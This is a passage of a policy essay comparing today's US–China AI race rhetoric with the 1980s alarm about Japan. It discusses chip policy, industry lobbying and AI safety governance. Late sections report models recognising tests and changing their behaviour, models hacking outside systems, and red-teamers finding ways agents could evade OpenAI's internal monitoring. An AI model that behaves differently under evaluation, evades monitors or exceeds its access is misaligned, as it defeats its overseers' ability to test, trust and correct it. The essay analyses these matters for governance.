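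These officials generally believed that the United States was already ahead. Their Action Plan called it the global leader in data centres, computing hardware and AI models, and Zhang (2026) notes that Washington had for years assumed its lead would last. Kahn similarly called AI the last bastion of American leadership in computing in 1982. A leader can reasonably worry about being overtaken, but how much depends on what the rival is trying to do.

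### China's published aims

Much of the American debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence, which would do it far better than people. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the commission's evidence "threadbare".

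China's official plans offer little support for the idea that its government is racing to AGI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. China's planners want to spread AI through industry, and their most urgent concerns are the economy and demographic problems. Japan's planners had much the same concerns in 1981, when they hoped computers would help an ageing country with a shrinking workforce. China's latest Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but in cautious wording for a national goal. The country's economic planners have compared AI to steam engines and electricity, which many countries could use at once.

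Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that American companies were racing one another to AGI and using China to justify it. They found that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. They also pointed to China's steps on safety, including a new association to represent it in international work on AI risks.

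Ó hÉigeartaigh developed the criticism in a book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction: The Rhetoric and Reality of the AI Race*. He concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He accepted that AI might at some point let the leading country hold its advantage indefinitely, in a passage from the same work quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), but he objected to the claim that China is already pursuing this.

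The critics are not fully independent of one another. Transformer's article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues rely on both. Transformer also discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, although the article criticises Anthropic's chief executive, among others.

The evidence also calls for caution. Governments do not publish all their plans, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, three leading Chinese AI developers, have said that they are pursuing AGI. These companies spend far less than their American competitors, but that may be partly because American export controls have left them short of advanced chips. The best evidence against a secret state race is that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power. A national AGI project would need such an effort, and it would be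 hard to hide.

Americans who feared Japan in 1983 could cite a Japanese plan for machines with nearly human intelligence, while those who now say the Chinese state is racing to AGI have no such document. But they can point to Chinese AI systems that already work very well, whereas ICOT had barely started when Feigenbaum and McCorduck visited it.

### Who gains from the threat

The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". His company had won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. Wang had also told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Kahn made a very similar claim in 1982, when he said Japan would outspend the United States five times over.

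Transformer gives other examples. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch". In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules on AI training material. Samm Sacks, a specialist on China, told Transformer that people in Washington could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. In 1983, researchers could do something similar by finding a military use for their work.

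Someone who profits from a warning may still be right. Feigenbaum had DARPA funding and two AI companies, but he was correct that Japan had overtaken American firms in memory chips. Transformer acknowledges that some of today's advocates are sincere, and none of the people it quotes has admitted to anything like Cooper's private view that Japan was behind. But self-interest is a good reason to check the claims against what the rival does.

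Companies also use the same argument to support opposite policies that suit their own businesses. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip sales to China so that democracies reach powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by selling its technology to the world.

People who invoke a rival now often want something different from what Cooper and Kahn wanted. In the 1980s, computer scientists cited Japan when asking for public money. Companies still cite China when seeking contracts, but also to oppose regulation. In 2024 California's legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. A website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

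A rule that delays American companies might help their Chinese competitors, but people who make the race argument usually don't say by how much. If a test takes two weeks and finds a serious fault once in every twenty releases, a company can compare the delay with the harm the test prevents. Arbel and Tokson think that race rhetoric discourages this ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments apply to drugs, cars and power stations. The alarm about Japan may have wasted money, but it did not stop legislators from passing safety rules for computers.

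Race rhetoric can also influence the rival. Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its plan, and a Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards. This is one anecdote, but Arbel and Tokson explain why the effect may be general: each country treats the other's spending as a sign of hostile intent and spends more in response. The 1981 Tokyo conference similarly helped prompt Strategic Computing, the Alvey Programme and the European programme ESPRIT.

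### The case for taking the competition seriously

Chinese developers are much closer to their American competitors than ICOT was to leading the world in AI. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. By 2025, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, Chinese companies were setting the global standard for models that anyone can download and adapt. Lowy Institute analysis adds that these models have customers abroad, including some American technology companies. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, though critical of American strategy, accepts that the competition and its risks are real.

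"Winning" also has more than one meaning. The claim that China is not racing to AGI is a strong reply to the commission that wanted a new Manhattan Project, but a weaker one to the Action Plan, which called for the largest AI industry and the power to set the world's technical standards. China's government does compete for those things, and free models and wide use in industry are good ways to get them. A country whose hospitals, banks and factories run on Chinese AI might find it difficult to switch later. However, neither side can win a contest for customers permanently, so such a contest gives less reason to hurry past safety tests.

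The argument for hurrying depends on the first meaning. As Amadori and colleagues describe it, AI becomes good enough to do most AI research, and the leading country's systems then improve themselves faster than its rivals can improve theirs, so its lead grows. It uses those systems to design weapons and defences, and eventually it can disarm its opponents with little loss. Feigenbaum and McCorduck also thought that the first country with reasoning machines would turn a small lead into a decisive one. They were wrong about ICOT's machines, which did not help anyone design much better ones. But AI programs now do much of the engineering behind new AI systems, so the fact that the earlier prediction failed is poor evidence against this one.

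Suppose two countries improve their AI at the same pace, but one is always *m* months behind. If AI capability doubles every *d* months, the leader's systems are 2^(*m*/*d*) times as capable as the follower's.

| Follower's delay | If capability doubles every 12 months | If capability doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 64 times |
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 1.06 times | 2 times |

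These figures are invented, and we have no single measure of capability that would let us use them as a forecast. They show why a six-month lead might matter little now but a great deal if AI began to speed up its own development. If leaks cut a follower's delay from six months to one, the leader's advantage would fall from 64 times to 2, even at the faster pace.

Arbel and Tokson argue that leaks would keep the delay short. Researchers publish their results and change jobs, and sometimes rivals only need to know that a method works, as DeepSeek's quick answer to o1 suggests. Companies can also train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its systems. This is evidence of determined competition, but also of how hard it is to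 keep a lead. Arbel and Tokson also doubt that AI's self-improvement would accelerate for long, because it would still need chips, factories and electricity.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues for racing on safety grounds. If the United States is well ahead, it can slow down at the most dangerous moment and use part of its lead to make its systems safe, which a country only a week ahead cannot do. The argument is logically sound, but it works only if the leader slows down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would, because the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. They also fear that China might attack first if it expected to lose everything. Hegseth's remark about imperfect alignment partly supports their doubt that the leader would slow down.

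### Which parts of AI are strategic

Ding and Dafoe found that American officials repeatedly misjudged which technologies were strategic during the rivalry with Japan. Their three tests for a strategic technology are importance, neglect by companies, and effects that stay within one country. AI models clearly pass the first. They probably pass the second, since a company would not bear all the harm an unsafe model could do. It is doubtful that they pass the third as long as competitors can match a new method within months.

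Advanced chips do better on the third test. A competitor cannot copy a chip factory by studying its products, because building one takes vast investment and skills that engineers learn on the job. Arbel and Tokson cite the machines that print the finest circuits as a technology where a lead has lasted decades. Many of the world's advanced chips also come from Taiwan, so a war or blockade there could cut off the supply. Chips were also the part of the Japanese challenge that most deserved attention in the 1980s, while the public worried about thinking machines.

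American policy has not followed this reasoning consistently. In December 2025, the government decided to allow sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. In January 2026, it stopped refusing such exports by default and began to judge each case separately. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* contrasts this with the Action Plan's talk of technological leadership. Officials would be unlikely to let China buy these chips if they really believed that the first country to reach superintelligence would rule the world.

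David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, instead thinks that winning means having the world run on American technology, and that it is better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Refusing to sell chips to China might slow its AI, or might simply give Chinese chip makers a protected market. The sales may be another misjudgement of what is strategic, but that is harder to show than a contradiction in the rhetoric.

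### Private money and working systems

DARPA's Strategic Computing programme cost about $1 billion over ten years, or very roughly $3 billion in today's money. Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least another $30 billion from private investors, about ten times the DARPA programme's inflation-adjusted cost.

In the 1980s, Congress slowed Strategic Computing by cutting its budget, and DARPA ended the land vehicle by cancelling a contract. If Congress stopped all federal spending on AI today, the companies developing it would carry on. They also have reasons to race that have little to do with China, since each could lose its customers to an American competitor. A government that wants them to be more careful therefore needs laws, conditions in its contracts or persuasion.

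The largest difference is in what the systems can do. DARPA's land vehicle struggled with shadows on a road, and the Pilot's Associate never entered service. AI programs now write software and machine-checked proofs. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The failures of the 1980s came from slow computers, hand-written rules and poor machine vision, so they are no reason to expect today's AI to stop improving.

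In 1984 Ornstein and his colleagues worried that AI might act inappropriately in situations nobody had foreseen. That worry is more pressing now because people use the systems. In the 1980s, unreliable systems mostly disappointed their sponsors before they could hurt anyone. A capable system can pass enough tests to enter service and then do harm in a situation the tests did not include.

Modern systems also create a problem for testers that the critics of the 1980s did not have to consider. Rendall and colleagues report that the most advanced models can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour. The rule that *n* trials without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 3/*n* assumes that a system behaves in the trials as it does in use. Suppose a model passes 3,000 trials but recognises nine in ten of them as tests and is always careful when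 it does. Only the other 300 trials tell us how it behaves in use, so the testers can rule out failure rates above

3 ÷ 300 = 1 in 100,

when they think they have ruled out anything above 1 in 1,000. Since they may not know which trials the model recognised, they cannot easily correct the figure.

A failure might also harm people far beyond the country responsible. When Martin Marietta's vehicle went off course, only its sponsors suffered. Rendall and colleagues fear that a superintelligent system pursuing the wrong goals could threaten everyone, whichever country built it. Imagine that a country that hurries has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of such a system, and a careful country has a 2 per cent chance. If the two chances are independent and both countries hurry, the chance that at least one loses control is

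1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 per cent.

If both are careful, the risk is about 4 per cent. These percentages are invented, and experts disagree widely about the real ones, but the example shows why a country might gain from its rival's caution as well as its own. The United States had no such interest in the safety of ICOT's machines in the 1980s. That possible gain is the strongest reason to cooperate with China on safety while competing with it in everything else, and it applies even if the rivalry is real.

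### How companies and officials handle warnings now

In the 1980s, DARPA kept its plans despite outside objections, and the systems in dispute stayed largely in laboratories. By 2026, some warnings came shortly before real incidents. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

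Outside critics can still have more influence than CPSR had. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described one case in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026). OpenAI automatically monitors the AI agents it uses internally, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. It gave two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, deep access to the monitoring system for three weeks. They found several ways an agent could escape notice. They also found that when their review began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. This was a serious gap, because a model can learn bad habits in training long before it is put to use.

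In *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published the same month, OpenAI says that it now monitors all such runs, and all evaluations, for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. DARPA made no comparable change after reading Brooks and Everett. The case suggests that specific tests of a working system are harder to ignore than general doubts about a plan. But OpenAI had chosen to give the researchers access, and a company that refused would have had fewer faults made public.

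A dispute over the same kind of contact ended with OpenAI dismissing three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company announced the dismissals on 9 October, citing a "breach of trust" and saying the three had broken rules on sensitive information. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that all three rejected this account and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

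Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right. Staff must protect a company's secrets, but an evaluator cannot do its work if employees are afraid to speak to it. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Brooks and Everett ran no such risk in 1984, because they were advisers with careers elsewhere, and Parnas chose to resign. Today, many of the people who best understand the dangers work for the companies they would have to criticise.

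Competition also makes promises of restraint hard to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause whether or not its competitors did. The Next Web article *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reported in November that critics had cited this decision in a public statement and accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. A defender could answer that if one careful company stops, less careful ones move ahead. This is the argument for a national race applied to companies, and it has the same weakness, since every competitor can use it to excuse itself.

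The government's main response so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start". The next month, the federal task force on AI told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

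The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies accepted in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

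These commitments are more definite than any DARPA made about reliability, and they apply to systems that people already use. But they are voluntary, and each company will choose its own auditor. Parnas complained in 1985 that everyone on the panel judging SDI's software stood to profit if the programme continued. An auditor who hopes to keep a client has a similar but weaker reason to be lenient.

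The public may also find it hard to judge the results. Anyone could read the dissents of Brooks and Everett once the Pentagon had printed them, but in September 2026 the voluntary framework under which the government reviews the most advanced AI systems was still confidential, and a group of policy organisations had to ask Trump to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). The accord also sets no date for auditors to finish, so a company could hire one by the deadline and release several new models before the auditor reports.
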